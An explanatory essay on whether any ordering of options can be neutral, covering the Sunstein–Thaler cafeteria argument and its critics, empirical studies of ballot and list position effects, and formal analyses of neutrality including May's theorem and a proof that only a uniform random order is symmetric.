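# Can any ordering of options be neutral when some order must be chosen?

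## The cafeteria example and the argument that no order is neutral

People encounter options in some order. A ballot has a name at the top, a menu has a first dish, and a chatbot's list of recommended cameras has one model above the rest. In many settings, people pick an item more often when it comes early than when it comes late, so whoever sets the order has some influence on the outcome, whether or not they want it. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure this effect. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about what it obliges the person in charge to do, and about whether some order favours no option at all. If one does, a planner who doesn't want to steer anyone could use it.

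The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler are the best-known sceptics about such an order, and their standard example is a cafeteria. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, had larger targets than lunch. They wanted employers and governments to steer people towards choices that would leave them better off, while keeping everyone free to choose otherwise. The obvious objection is that institutions should not steer people at all, and the cafeteria is meant to show that this is not on offer. Its director has to decide which foods to serve, what goes into them, and in what order they stand along the line. She notices that customers take more of whatever comes early. She could pick:

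1. the order that she thinks would leave customers best off, all things considered;
2. an order at random;
3. the order that she thinks would make customers as obese as possible;
4. the order that gives customers what she thinks they would choose on their own.

Sunstein and Thaler say that strategy 1 appears paternalistic, but they ask whether anyone would advocate 2 or 3, dismissing the random order with only a rhetorical question. They accept that opponents of paternalism would want strategy 4, but doubt that the cafeteria director can carry it out, since customers whose picks depend on the order may have no settled preference for her to copy. Competition limits her, because a cafeteria with healthy but terrible-tasting food would lose its customers, but they think she still has considerable freedom to choose.

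The list of strategies varies between versions. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003), a shorter paper for economists, has only three and omits giving customers what they would choose on their own. The 2008 book *Nudge* moves the example to a city's school cafeterias and names the director Carolyn. Kelly, in *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice*, quotes the book's five options. Carolyn can do what is best for the students, randomise, try to match what they would pick anyway, push the products of whichever suppliers offer the largest bribes, or maximise profits. The last two replace the earlier plan to fatten everyone.

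This is a fairer test. In the 2003 list, the paternalistic strategy wins partly because the alternatives are weak, since nobody runs a cafeteria to make people obese. But many people do arrange shelves for profit, and anyone who thinks they should stop needs to give them a reason.

### Two terms

*Choice architecture* is the way options appear to a person, including their order, layout and default (what happens if the person does nothing). A *nudge* is a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban removes options.

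The book's wording mentions only economic incentives. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, point out that a 10,000-volt electric shock would then count as a nudge, so they follow the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch in counting time, trouble and social sanctions as well as economic incentives. The order of dishes along a counter counts as a nudge under either wording.

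Hansen and Jespersen read the book's definitions as allowing choice architecture to exist without an architect. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, instead reserve the term for arrangements that somebody made with their effect on behaviour in mind, and call everything else a choice environment.

### The argument in five steps

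Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone must choose some order.
2. The order affects what people choose.
3. So the planner influences people's choices whichever order she picks.
4. So no order is neutral.
5. So she should pick the order that serves people best.

The claim that someone must choose seems safe for a cafeteria, where the food on a line has to be in some order. Sunstein and Thaler support it with cases about defaults. An employer with a retirement savings plan needs some rule for employees who never return the form, and that rule need not be "save nothing". The employer could instead set no default and require everyone to tick a box, but Sunstein and Thaler answer that compulsory ticking is also a policy with its own effects, and that some employees would rather not have to choose. Orders are if anything harder to avoid than defaults, because a form that makes people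 tick "in" or "out" has no default but still lists one box before the other.

The cafeteria example assumes that the order of the food affects what people choose. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, in *Choice Architecture*, call the example hypothetical, and Kelly remarks that its link between food order and food choice is an unproven assertion. The assumed effect also differs between versions. In the 2003 version, early items are chosen more often, while in the later chapter, items at the beginning or end of the line are chosen more often than those in the middle.

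The real-world data in the 2003 article are about defaults. In one study that Sunstein and Thaler cite, initial enrolment in a savings plan rose from 49% to 86% when the employer signed people up automatically and let them opt out. New Jersey's default car insurance left out the full right to sue, and only about 20% of drivers there acquired it. In Pennsylvania, where the default included that right, 75% kept it. These effects are large, but setting a default is different from ordering options, so they are stronger evidence that presentation matters in general than that order does.

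If the claim about order is true, each order influences choices in the sense that the other order would have led to different ones. Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 customers take an apple when apples come before buns, and 45 do when buns come first. At least 15 lunches then depend on the order the director chooses. Influence can't mean much more than that here, because there is no line without an order to compare these two with. Kelly uses the word in this thin sense, to mean that the planner's decision affects what people choose, and accepts that such influence is unavoidable. Step 3 is therefore acceptable.

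### From "influences" to "is not neutral"

Step 4 is less secure than it looks, because "neutral" can mean more than one thing. If it means "leads to the same choices as any other order would", then saying that no order is neutral just repeats that every order influences people, which the example of the apples and buns proves. But "neutral" can also describe the director's motive or the method she used to pick the order. Suppose she tosses a coin and the buns go first. Fifteen fewer people eat apples than if the coin had landed the other way, but she had no wish to sell buns, and the coin gave apples the same chance. Similarly, a football referee's coin toss may leave one side playing into the wind for the first half, and nobody accuses the referee of taking sides. Nothing in steps 1 to 3 contradicts someone who calls the coin-toss order neutral in this sense.

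To reach step 4, the argument therefore needs a further premise, that an order is neutral only if it makes no difference to what people choose. *Nudge* reaches that step through an analogy with buildings, which Hansen and Jespersen set out. According to the analogy, an architect must eventually put up a particular building, a choice architect must likewise settle on a particular arrangement, and neither design can be "neutral". The analogy supports the claims that someone must choose and that the choice has effects well, but it doesn't help decide what people mean by "neutral" when they ask a planner to be neutral, or what they ought to mean.

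The last step needs a moral premise. That no order is neutral does not by itself imply that the director should pick the one that is best for her customers, or best by any other standard. Kelly stresses this point. The director can use psychology to predict which arrangement will sell more salad, but not to decide whether selling more salad is her job.

In Kelly's example, the director of a cafeteria in Ohio must choose which of two dishes to feature in its one prominent spot. Californian greens with Chilean sea bass are better for the customers' health, while a local egg salad avoids the environmental harm of transport. A director who cares about her customers' welfare features the fish, but one who cares about everybody's welfare may feature the egg salad, because Kelly stipulates that the environmental gain is larger than the health gain. Both directors mean well and have read the same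 research. In a companion case, a legislator has to word a referendum on property tax. She can describe the proposal as a rise of 2% over last year or as keeping the same rate of increase as before, and she expects the second wording to win more votes. If she thinks that low taxes are good for the voters but that higher taxes would help the worst-off, who mostly do not vote, then she should use the first wording according to paternalism and the second according to the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice.

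The phrase "serves people best" in step 5 doesn't specify which people. Some of the book's favourite nudges do not mainly serve the person nudged. Schiphol airport in Amsterdam etched a fly into its urinals to improve men's aim, and Kelly points out that this benefits the cleaners, or whoever pays them. Similarly, making organ donation the default mostly benefits people who need organs.

Kelly tries to supply the missing premise on Sunstein and Thaler's behalf. He argues that people who have power over others' choices have a duty to use it for those others' benefit, as a trustee does. This position is respectable, but a utilitarian or a follower of Rawls would reject it, and facts about cafeterias can't settle the disagreement.

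### Influence, nudging and paternalism

The argument's defenders have claimed at different times that influence, nudging, or paternalism is unavoidable, and these claims differ greatly in strength.

Paternalism is the easiest to deal with because the 2003 article defines it. A policy is paternalistic if it attempts to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off. By that definition, at least two of the director's four strategies are not paternalistic: arranging the food at random and arranging it to make customers obese. Giving customers what they would choose on their own is arguably not paternalistic either, since Sunstein and Thaler themselves attribute that strategy to anti-paternalists. Ivanković and Moles use a slightly different list of four strategies, which comes from the 2008 version and includes profit, and they also count two that are not paternalistic.

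Sunstein and Thaler write that a form of paternalism "cannot be avoided", but they seem to have changed what they mean by the word. In the shorter paper they define a paternalistic policy by its goal, yet two pages later they say that what is often unavoidable is paternalism "in the form of effects on individual choices", which are not goals. Both 2003 papers also describe the alternatives to paternalism as unattractive. They may be, but that doesn't make paternalism unavoidable. Kelly considers a more charitable reading, that paternalism is the only option left for a planner with decent intentions. He rejects that too, because the director who features the egg salad has decent intentions without being paternalistic.

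By 2008, Kelly notes, the explicit claim about paternalism had gone, and the book said instead that nudges are inevitable. Whether that is true depends almost entirely on the definition. If a nudge is any feature of the arrangement that predictably shifts behaviour and leaves the options open, then nudges can occur without anyone doing the nudging, and Kelly agrees that planners cannot avoid them. Hansen and Jespersen think a nudge requires somebody who intends the influence, so accidental effects do not count and we are not always being nudged. Ivanković and Moles read the book as also requiring that a nudge make people better off by their own judgment, which a planner can choose not to attempt. Even without that requirement, they add, a planner could influence people without nudging them by putting the desserts so far away that fetching one is a real nuisance.

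So the claim that nudging is unavoidable either means little more than that influence is unavoidable, or it is false. The first two premises support only the claim about influence. Ivanković and Moles call that claim trivially true and report that opponents of nudging hardly dispute it.

### Where the replies aim

Some critics reject the claim that someone must choose the order. A lottery could set it, or an institution could keep people with behavioural expertise away from the job. Ivanković and Moles discuss both proposals and cite T. M. Wilkinson for the idea that a random layout puts no one under anyone else's control. The order would still affect what people eat, but these critics deny that a planner must be the source of that influence, so their replies also block step 3.

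Gregory Mitchell disputed the premise that order affects choices. He argued that order influences people only while they are subject to irrational tendencies, which they can overcome, and he cited evidence that asking people to give reasons for their choices can weaken the effect of wording.

Hausman and Welch don't dispute either premise. They agree that the placement of the dishes would affect some students' choices whatever Carolyn did. But they maintain, in a passage quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, that calculated shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another", and that unplanned influence does not. They therefore dispute step 4, at least if a neutral arrangement means one that nobody uses to exercise power over anybody. Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, defends the planners against the same objection.

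Kelly criticizes the argument's final step, choosing the order that serves people best. Till Grüne-Yanoff also criticized this step, observing that a government can decide that it is not its role to improve people's welfare through the design of their choices.

Ivanković and Moles themselves want to rescue part of the argument by giving up its conclusion and adding the condition that the director can reliably predict what each arrangement will do, including the one she would get by leaving the line alone. She then cannot avoid choosing among known effects, so, they argue, she earns no moral credit for leaving the line alone. Their version does not specify what she should aim at. She may still have to choose between health, profit and fairness, and the fact that she cannot avoid influencing people does not help her decide.

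## How much order changes what people choose

*Order of meals at the counter and distance between options* (Garnett, Marteau and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment close to the cafeteria Sunstein and Thaler imagined. The researchers alternated the order of the vegetarian and meat dishes at two Cambridge colleges and recorded what people bought. In one college, putting the vegetarian dish first raised its share of sales by 4.6 percentage points in one comparison and 6.2 in another. In the other college, it had no clear effect overall, and in one analysis the vegetarian share at lunch was 6.7 points lower when the vegetarian dish came first. The University of Cambridge, in its account of the study, attributes the difference to distance. The dishes were 181 cm apart in the first college but only 85 cm apart in the second, where people could presumably see both before deciding. That is plausible,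 but other differences between the colleges could also explain the results.

So a director can't assume there is a *position effect*, a change in how often people choose an option caused only by its place in the order. She would have to test for one at her own counter, and she might not find it.

### Ballots

Elections offer more evidence than cafeterias, because some places order candidates by lot. California has done so since 1975. Before each election, officials draw the 26 letters at random and sort surnames by that order instead of the usual alphabet. If W is drawn first, Wilson is listed above Adams. A candidate's place on the ballot therefore doesn't depend on how good or well known she is, so any advantage that first-listed candidates show over many races must come from the place itself.

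In *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, Meredith and Salant (2012) used this lottery to study 7,846 local races for city councils, school boards and community college boards between 1995 and 2008. They compared the number of winners from each ballot position with the number expected if position made no difference. For example, in 523 of the races five candidates competed for two seats, so each position should have produced about 209 winners. From the top of the ballot to the bottom, the actual numbers were 247, 213, 200, 174 and 212.

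Over all the races, first-listed candidates would be expected to win 50.3% of the time if order had no effect, but they won 55.1%. This 4.8-point difference means that name order put the first candidate into office in about one race in twenty. Meredith and Salant also give the figure as one in ten, counting only the races that the first candidate would otherwise have lost. Most of the loss fell on candidates listed in the middle, who won 2.5 points less often than expected, while those listed second or last did only slightly worse than expected. The effect remained even with two candidates for one seat, where the first-listed candidate won 53.1% of the time.

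The effect can disappear in better-known races. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, studied 473 candidates in 80 statewide races in California between 1978 and 2002. For statewide offices, California rotates the names across its 80 assembly districts. The candidate listed first in one district moves to the bottom in the next, and everyone else moves up one place. Ho and Imai could therefore compare each candidate's vote share in the districts where she was listed first with her share elsewhere.

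In general elections, Democrats gained 0.05 percentage points from being listed first, and Republicans lost 0.06. The standard errors are about half a point, so the true effect could be as large as one point, but not five. Minor-party candidates typically gained between 0.2 and 0.6 points, which is a lot for candidates with very few votes. In primaries, where the party label doesn't help voters tell the candidates apart, Democrats and Republicans each gained about two points. Candidates for the one nonpartisan office, Superintendent of Public Instruction, gained about two points in general elections and more than three in primaries. Ho and Imai calculate that the order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primary races.

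These results conflict with an often-repeated claim about the 2000 presidential election. Krosnick, Miller and Tichy had reported that George W. Bush's vote share in California was more than nine points higher where his name came first than where it came last. The MIT Election Lab still lists this finding in an explainer updated in October 2026. California made only one draw for the whole state, and with seven candidates the rotation put Bush first in every seventh district. Ho and Imai reproduced the nine-point figure but found that those districts happened to have more registered Republicans. Voters had registered before the election, so the ballot can't have caused that difference, yet registration varies with Bush's ballot position in almost exactly the way his vote does. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other places instead of only the last, the difference fell to about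 one point, which they could not distinguish from zero.

Rotating the order by precinct makes this kind of accident less likely, because it spreads each candidate's turns at the top over many small areas. New York City did this in its 1998 Democratic primary. According to an MIT Election Lab explainer, Jonathan Koppell and Jennifer Steen found that candidates did better when listed first than in other positions in almost 90% of the contests. The explainer also describes Darren Grant's study of nearly five decades of Wyoming elections, which found that laws listing the prevailing party first raised its candidate's vote share by two points or more. That result is harder to reconcile with Ho and Imai's near-zero effect for the major parties.

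A lottery also has to be conducted honestly. Meredith and Salant point to the Russian regional elections of March 2007, in which a supposedly random draw put the party United Russia first in eight of 14 regions. A fair draw would have put it first in about two on average, and the probability of eight or more is below 1 in 2,000.

### An email to economists

Knowing a subject does not necessarily make people immune to position effects. A good test is an email from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates economists' working papers. Each Monday the NBER sends more than 23,000 subscribers a list of that week's new papers, usually around 20 of them. During the period studied in *It's Good to Be First*, by Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, the order followed the papers' serial numbers, which depended on when each paper cleared administrative checks.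 The order was not deliberately randomised, but the study found no significant relation between a paper's place and signs of its quality, such as a highly cited author.

The first paper on the list got 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. Views and downloads decreased down the list but rose again for the last paper. The effect on citations is the most striking, because citing a paper takes more thought than clicking on a link, and most people who do it are researchers. If anything, these figures are too low, because about half the subscribers receive only the topics they have asked for, so a paper in fifth place on the full list may have been at the top of theirs. In September 2015 the NBER began to randomise the order separately for each email.

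Percentages like these look larger than the election figures partly because they measure different things. If one paper among 20 gets a third more views, the extra views are a small share of that week's total, whereas the 4.8 points are an increase in the chance of winning a seat.

### Why the first option gains

The usual explanation is *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's word for taking the first option that is good enough. A satisficing voter reads down the ballot and stops at the first acceptable name. Ho and Imai propose a version in which considering each further name takes some effort, and the voter stops when she no longer expects the next one to be worth it. This version fits their results well. It implies larger effects where there are many candidates, little information and no useful party labels, and small effects where voters have already decided.

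Other explanations emphasize fatigue or memory. People may look for reasons to support each candidate and tire as they go, so they find the most reasons for the early names. They may also remember the beginning and end of a list better than its middle, which would help the last option as well as the first. Or they may take first place as a recommendation. That would be sensible in the many American states that list the major parties first, but not in California, where a lottery determines which name comes first.

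Meredith and Salant tested satisficing using races with more than one seat. A voter with two or three votes still has at least one left when she reaches the second name, so satisficing would give the first and second candidates the same chance of winning. However, in the 3,402 races with at least two winners and two losers, the first candidate won 52.3% of the time and the second won 45.4%.

Ballots from a school board election in Fullerton, California, suggest that at most a minority of voters don't realise they have more than one vote, since about two-thirds of the people who voted in that race used all three. Meredith and Salant also worked out what would happen if everyone cast a single vote. If F is the chance that a candidate falls below a voter's standard, the voter picks the first name with probability 1 − F, the second with probability F(1 − F), and the third with probability F²(1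 − F). (If nobody meets her standard, she takes the best of them, which adds the same amount to every position.) The gap between first and second is therefore (1 − F)², and the gap between second and third is F times as large. The observed gap of 6.9 points between first and second gives F ≈ 0.74, so the next gap should have been about 5 points, but it was 1.4.

So satisficing with a fixed standard can't fully explain the results, although a standard that changes as the voter reads might fit better. Meredith and Salant suspect that people pay more attention to the top and bottom of a list. Feenberg and colleagues reach a similar view of the economists. Satisficing and fatigue would both make attention fall gradually from one paper to the next. Feenberg and colleagues found some gradual decline, but the jump at first place was larger than that would produce. They think subscribers skim the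 email, looking at a paper or two before something interrupts them. Some evidence that first place mattered less in summer, when people may have more time, fits this explanation.

It is harder to say how many people treat being listed first as a recommendation. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, observes that voters would probably deny that being listed first is a reason to choose a candidate if they considered the question. So voters probably don't consciously infer a recommendation from ballot order, though a diner might reasonably assume that a restaurant lists its best dish first.

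### Layouts without a first place

If order affects choices because people go through options in sequence, a planner could try to remove the sequence, which would challenge the premise that somebody must choose an order. Parmer describes a technology firm whose "Wellness Guru" is designing the staff cafeteria. He could guide employees along a path with fruit at the entrance and cookies at the end, or use an open floor plan with each kind of food clearly marked and equally visible and accessible from the main entrance. An employee who takes the first acceptable food she comes to will take what the designer put first on the path, but the open floor plan doesn't put any food first.

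The Cambridge result gives this idea some support, since the order of the dishes stopped mattering where they stood close together. Open rooms, circular ballots and product grids may well weaken the position effect, particularly if different people start in different places, but the planner still has to decide what goes where. An open room has a left and a right side, and people will notice one counter before the others. A circle of names on a ballot has a name at twelve o'clock, and a grid of products on a screen has a top left corner, where readers of English usually start.

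They also work only when people can take in all the options at a glance. That is possible with four lunch counters, harder with 45 working papers, and impossible in speech. Gelfand, in *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge*, discusses a doctor who must explain five treatments one at a time and knows that many patients stop listening once they hear of one that is good enough. A circular ballot has the same problem when someone reads it aloud to a blind voter.

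The planner could instead show nothing and ask people what they want. A customer who asks for lentil soup before seeing the counter can't have been influenced by the order of the dishes on it. This is probably the cleanest way to avoid the effect of order, but it works only for people who already know the options. It also favours famous options, as a ballot with a blank space and no names would favour the incumbent. A patient who has just learned that she is ill can tell her doctor how much she minds pain or wants to live longer, and that may help the doctor rule out unsuitable treatments. But she can't name the treatment, and if two or three suitable ones remain, the doctor has to describe one of them first.

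### Warnings and reasons

People might still be able to resist the influence of an order that has to stay. Gelfand proposes that doctors use a *meta-nudge*, which means telling patients about an influence the doctors can't avoid having, in order to weaken it. In his main example, a surgeon's scrubs may make patients more likely to agree to surgery, so she could tell them about that effect. Similarly, a note at the top of a ballot could explain that candidates listed first get extra votes and that this one was placed first by lot.

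Gelfand bases his hope on research about priming, in which an earlier cue affects a later judgment. Hans-Peter Erb and colleagues found that people could override such a cue when someone drew their attention to it, but that they sometimes overcorrected. Overcorrection is a problem for the proposal because, if voters who read the note start to avoid the first name, the order still affects the result and the candidate listed first has a fair complaint.

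Gelfand says he knows of no studies that test a warning on nudges themselves, but one on defaults already existed. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form that tells doctors which treatments to give someone who is too ill to say. The form already had an answer ticked for each of five treatments, such as a feeding tube. These answers favoured prolonging life for half the participants and comfort for the other half. Among participants who were not warned about this beforehand, 46.9% chose comfort on average when it was the default, and 30.2% when it was not. Among those who were warned, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%. The warning cut the default's effect from about 17 percentage points to about 10.

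Some participants learned about the defaults only afterwards and then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. An 11-point gap remained, and reluctance to make the effort of unticking a box can't explain it.

The result for defaults may not carry over to orderings. Keeping a default saves effort, whereas marking the third name on a ballot takes no more effort than marking the first. On the other hand, Loewenstein and colleagues told everyone that other participants had the opposite default, so nobody had good grounds to take it as advice. A note about a ballot lottery would give voters much the same information. California already publicises its draw, and Ho and Imai acknowledge that this could reduce the effects they measured. There were still effects in local races and primaries despite the publicity, though it is unclear how many voters had heard of the lottery.

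Another part of the experiment resembles the statewide elections. The form also asked about the overall goal of care, and more than 75% of answers favoured comfort whichever default people were given. The default made no difference to those answers, so there was no effect for a warning to reduce.

Gregory Mitchell suggests making people think harder. He has evidence that giving reasons for a choice weakens the effect of wording, so it might weaken order effects too. Parmer asks whether people who see better reasons to choose otherwise will actually break the habit of taking the first acceptable option, and says that as far as he knows nobody has studied this directly. Asking for reasons seems likely to help when the chooser has relevant knowledge that she hasn't used. A diner who has to say why she wants the burger may remember that she had one yesterday. But a voter who has to justify her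 choice among four unknown school board candidates has no such knowledge to draw on.

Mitchell also treats the influence of order as a symptom of irrationality, which is doubtful in the case of satisficing, or taking the first good-enough option. Gelfand quotes the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who argues that satisficing is rational when getting more information isn't worth it. Parmer adds that weighing every relevant consideration would take more time and working memory than people usually have. Someone with ten minutes for lunch has a good reason to take the first decent sandwich, and she would have taken a different one for the same reason if the sandwiches had been in another order.

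A warning doesn't change this either. An economist who is warned that the first paper in Monday's email deserves no more attention than the other 19 may still have time to read only three, and she has to start somewhere. If the warning persuades enough of her colleagues to start at the bottom, the last paper will get the extra readers.

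## What it means to call an order neutral

A director who can't remove the influence of order may still want to call her own order neutral. Whether that is accurate depends on which of several meanings she has in mind. Political philosophers have argued over the same word in debating whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of how to live. A government is in much the same position as the director, because its laws affect how people live whatever it does. Some critics conclude that a neutral state is impossible.

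Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, breaks policy-making into three parts: with certain intentions, the state adopts a policy, from which one can expect certain effects. Someone who wants neutrality may look for it in any of these parts, and Patten divides intentions further into the aim of a policy and the fundamental reason for it. Applied to lists, with some help from voting theory, this gives four senses. An order is

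- *neutral in intention* if the planner did not choose it in order to favour any option;
- *neutral in procedure* if the rule that produces it treats all options alike, so that swapping their names only swaps their places;
- *neutral in effect* if it leaves each option with the share of choices it would have on some stated baseline;
- *neutral in justification* if the reasons for it do not depend on a judgment that some options are better than others.

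In *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, Tahzib (2019) distinguishes intention, the reasons that moved somebody to act, from justification, the reasons that count in favour of the act. If a director puts salad first because her cousin grows lettuce, her intention is not neutral, but there may be a neutral justification for the same order, such as a socket for the fridge at that end of the line. Tahzib also distinguishes the reasons officials give in public from good reasons that exist whether or not anyone gives them. For lists, it makes sense to count unstated reasons too, since planners rarely explain the order they choose.

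Good reasons and intentions don't seem to be enough for neutrality. Patten's example is a legislature that gives one church special privileges. The legislators have no view on whether its teachings are true, but they expect people to respect the state more if it is linked with the majority's religion. Their reason is neutral, yet an official church is a standard example of a state taking sides. Similarly, a shop might sell first place on its shelves to the highest bidder and use the money to lower all its prices. The shop need not think the winning brand is better than the others, but the makers of the other brands would be unlikely to call the shelf neutral.

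Philosophers disagree about whether the intention is neutral in such cases. Matthew Kramer, whose view Tahzib discusses, thinks that intentions cover means as well as ends, so a state that promotes a religion to keep the peace intends to favour that religion. Tahzib replies that people can intend a means without intending everything it causes. For example, the shop intends to put the brand first, but it might be just as happy if no customer noticed.

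Judging policies by their effects has the opposite problem, because almost no policy counts as neutral. Patten takes this argument from Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), among others. Basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to survive, since people are free to leave them, and a fair distribution of money is hard on people with expensive tastes. Liberals do not think they owe anyone compensation for these effects.

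Patten proposes *neutrality of treatment*, which compares the help or burdens the state gives each option, not the results. A philanthropist funding two worthy projects would treat them neutrally by giving them equal sums, rather than whatever sums would make them equally successful. A town that opens its playing field to any team treats softball and cricket equally, even if there are too few cricketers for a game. A state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in another at 25% treats the two ways of life unequally, even if the difference changes nobody's behaviour.

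This is close to neutrality in procedure, but the two can differ when the options are in a list. The philanthropist can divide the money, but a director can't put two dishes first. She can let them take turns, which is *rotation*, or she can draw lots. A single draw is neutral in procedure, but it gives one dish the whole advantage of being first, as if the philanthropist had tossed a coin for the entire sum.

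### Why no fixed rule treats all options alike

Voting theory has an exact version of neutrality in procedure. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered n voters choosing between two options, x and y. Write Dᵢ = 1 if voter i prefers x, −1 if she prefers y, and 0 if she is indifferent. A voting rule f turns these numbers into a result, coded in the same way. The rule is neutral if

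f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ).

Under a neutral rule, if every voter's preference flips, the result flips too. Casper Storm Hansen (2009), in slides that share the title of May's paper, gives a rule that fails this test because x needs a two-thirds majority to win. If 60 of 100 voters prefer x, y wins, and if they all change sides, y still wins.

May proved that majority rule is the only rule that is neutral, treats all voters alike, always gives a definite result (which may be a tie), and responds positively when a voter moves towards an option. The important step of the proof for lists is the one that deals with ties. Suppose equal numbers of voters prefer x and y, and the rule picks x. If every voter's preference is reversed, neutrality requires the rule to pick y. But the numbers on each side are still equal, and a rule that treats voters alike depends only on those numbers, so it must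 pick x again. The rule can avoid this contradiction only by declaring a tie.

Unlike a committee, a list can't record a tie, because anyone who writes "apples and buns" has already put apples first. The contradiction between being neutral and having to choose an order therefore remains.

A fixed rule always returns the same list for the same input. A rule is *symmetric* if renaming the options changes its list only by renaming the entries in the same way. No fixed rule whose only input is the set of options can be symmetric. Suppose such a rule returns the list (A, B) for the set {A, B}. If we swap the names A and B, symmetry requires the list (B, A). But a set has no order, so {B, A} is the same set as {A, B}, and a fixed rule must return (A, B) again. The same contradiction follows if the rule returns (B, A) for the original set.

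Adding more options doesn't remove the problem. Let L be the list the rule returns for a set S, and let π be a renaming that swaps two of the options in S. The renamed set π(S) is the same set as S, so the rule returns L again. But symmetry requires it to return π(L), which is a different list.

A rule that draws lots can be symmetric. With two options, let p be the probability that it returns (A, B). Symmetry under swapping the names requires (B, A) to have probability p too. The two probabilities add up to 1, so p is ½. With m options there are m! possible lists (m! is m × (m − 1) × … × 1), and for any two of them, exactly one renaming turns the first into the second. For example, (A, B, C) becomes (C, A, B) if A becomes C, B becomes A and C becomes B. By symmetry, all the lists therefore have the same probability, 1/m!. This is the *uniform random order*, the only symmetric rule.

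A rule for ordering options may not be neutral even if it gives every option an equal chance of each place. Suppose a rule keeps three options in a fixed circle and picks only the starting point at random, so that (A, B, C), (B, C, A) and (C, A, B) each have probability ⅓. Every option is first, second and last equally often, but B comes straight after A in two of the three lists and never straight after C. If readers tend to reject A and take the next acceptable option, B has an advantage.

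May's axiom and this proof also differ in what they cover. The axiom takes the votes as given, so a majority count can be neutral even if the order of names on the ballot influenced the votes.

### Rules that use a feature of the options

The proof assumes that the rule can use only the set of options. Real planners also know names, prices and dates of arrival. If the rule is "cheapest first", swapping the labels A and B on two sandwiches without changing their prices leaves the sandwiches in the same order, and only the labels change places. Symmetry requires no more than this, so a fixed rule can be symmetric if it uses a feature such as price.

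But "cheapest first" treats two sandwiches alike only if they cost the same. Swapping their prices would swap their places in the order. So the planner has to explain why price should matter, which the proof doesn't show. If two sandwiches do cost the same, price can't determine which goes first, and she needs another feature or a random draw.

The choice of feature can also give a planner so much freedom that she could decide which order she wants and then look for a feature that produces it. If one camera is the cheapest, another the lightest and a third the sharpest, a shop can put any of them first with a simple rule. With two cameras, price alone can produce either order, because someone has to choose whether the cheaper or the more expensive one goes first.

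Even a lottery can fail to be symmetric if it depends on the candidates' names. California lists candidates by a randomly shuffled alphabet instead of shuffling the candidates themselves. Suppose Adams, Allen and Baker are running. Baker is listed first whenever B is drawn before A, which happens half the time. Otherwise Adams or Allen is first, depending on whether D or L is drawn earlier. So Baker has a ½ chance of being listed first, while Adams and Allen have ¼ each.

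Perhaps the most attractive feature to use is what people want. The director could ask customers to rank the dishes and use their votes to set the order. Ties are again the difficulty, and with three dishes they can be less obvious. Suppose three customers submit the rankings (A, B, C), (B, C, A) and (C, A, B). Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three rankings. A rule that treats customers alike and dishes alike would therefore have to return a list that stays the same under this renaming, but no such list exists. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) credits Hervé Moulin with the general condition that a rule can treat voters alike, treat options alike and always give a definite answer only if the number of voters has no factor in common with m!, where m is the number of options. With three options, that rules out every number of voters divisible by two or three.

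Many voting systems break ties with a fixed order of the options' names. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) shows that another method can do much better. In its model, where chance plays some part in the votes, the worst-case probability that a fixed order treats voters or options unequally falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of voters. A hundred times as many voters might make the problem only ten times rarer. The paper proposes considering only the rankings whose number of votes no other ranking shares, and breaking the tie with the most common of these. With four options, the probability then falls at least as fast as one over the sixth power of the number of voters.

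So ties need not be a serious problem in a large electorate. The greater difficulty for a cafeteria or a shop is that the voters must already have encountered the options, probably in some order.

### Neutral in effect, compared with what?

An order can be neutral in effect only relative to a baseline, and reasonable baselines lead to different conclusions. In the earlier example of apples and buns, 60 of 100 customers choose apples in one order and 45 in the other. If everyone else takes a bun and nobody avoids an item because it is first, then 45 people always take apples, 40 always take buns, and 15 take whichever comes first. The 85 whose choice stays the same are *consistent choosers*, and the 15 are *order-followers*.

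One possible baseline is equal shares, or 50 apples. Another is the shares the options would have with no position effect. To work these out, the director needs to know what the 15 order-followers would choose if position didn't affect them. If they would split evenly, the baseline is 52.5 apples. A third is the shares among consistent choosers, 45 out of 85 of whom choose apples, or 52.9%. Neither order produces any of these shares.

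The three baselines are close here because few people follow the order. They may be far apart on a ballot with two little-known candidates. Suppose that 20 of 100 voters would always vote for Lopez, 5 would always vote for Reed, and 75 would vote for whoever is listed first. Lopez's baseline is 50% on equal shares, 57.5% if the order-followers would otherwise split evenly, and 80% among consistent choosers. Listing each candidate first on half the ballots gives Lopez 57.5%, which is neutral on the even-split baseline but 22.5 points too low on the consistent-chooser baseline. Identifying the consistent choosers also requires further assumptions.

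The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that this problem undermines neutrality in general. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) recounts his example of Uruguay, which had no dealings with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something that only one side was short of. If not helping that side counts as hindering it, Uruguay has to start sending supplies to be neutral. But on the ordinary understanding, sending them would end its neutrality. Raz concludes that there are always different baselines and no rational grounds for preferring one over another.

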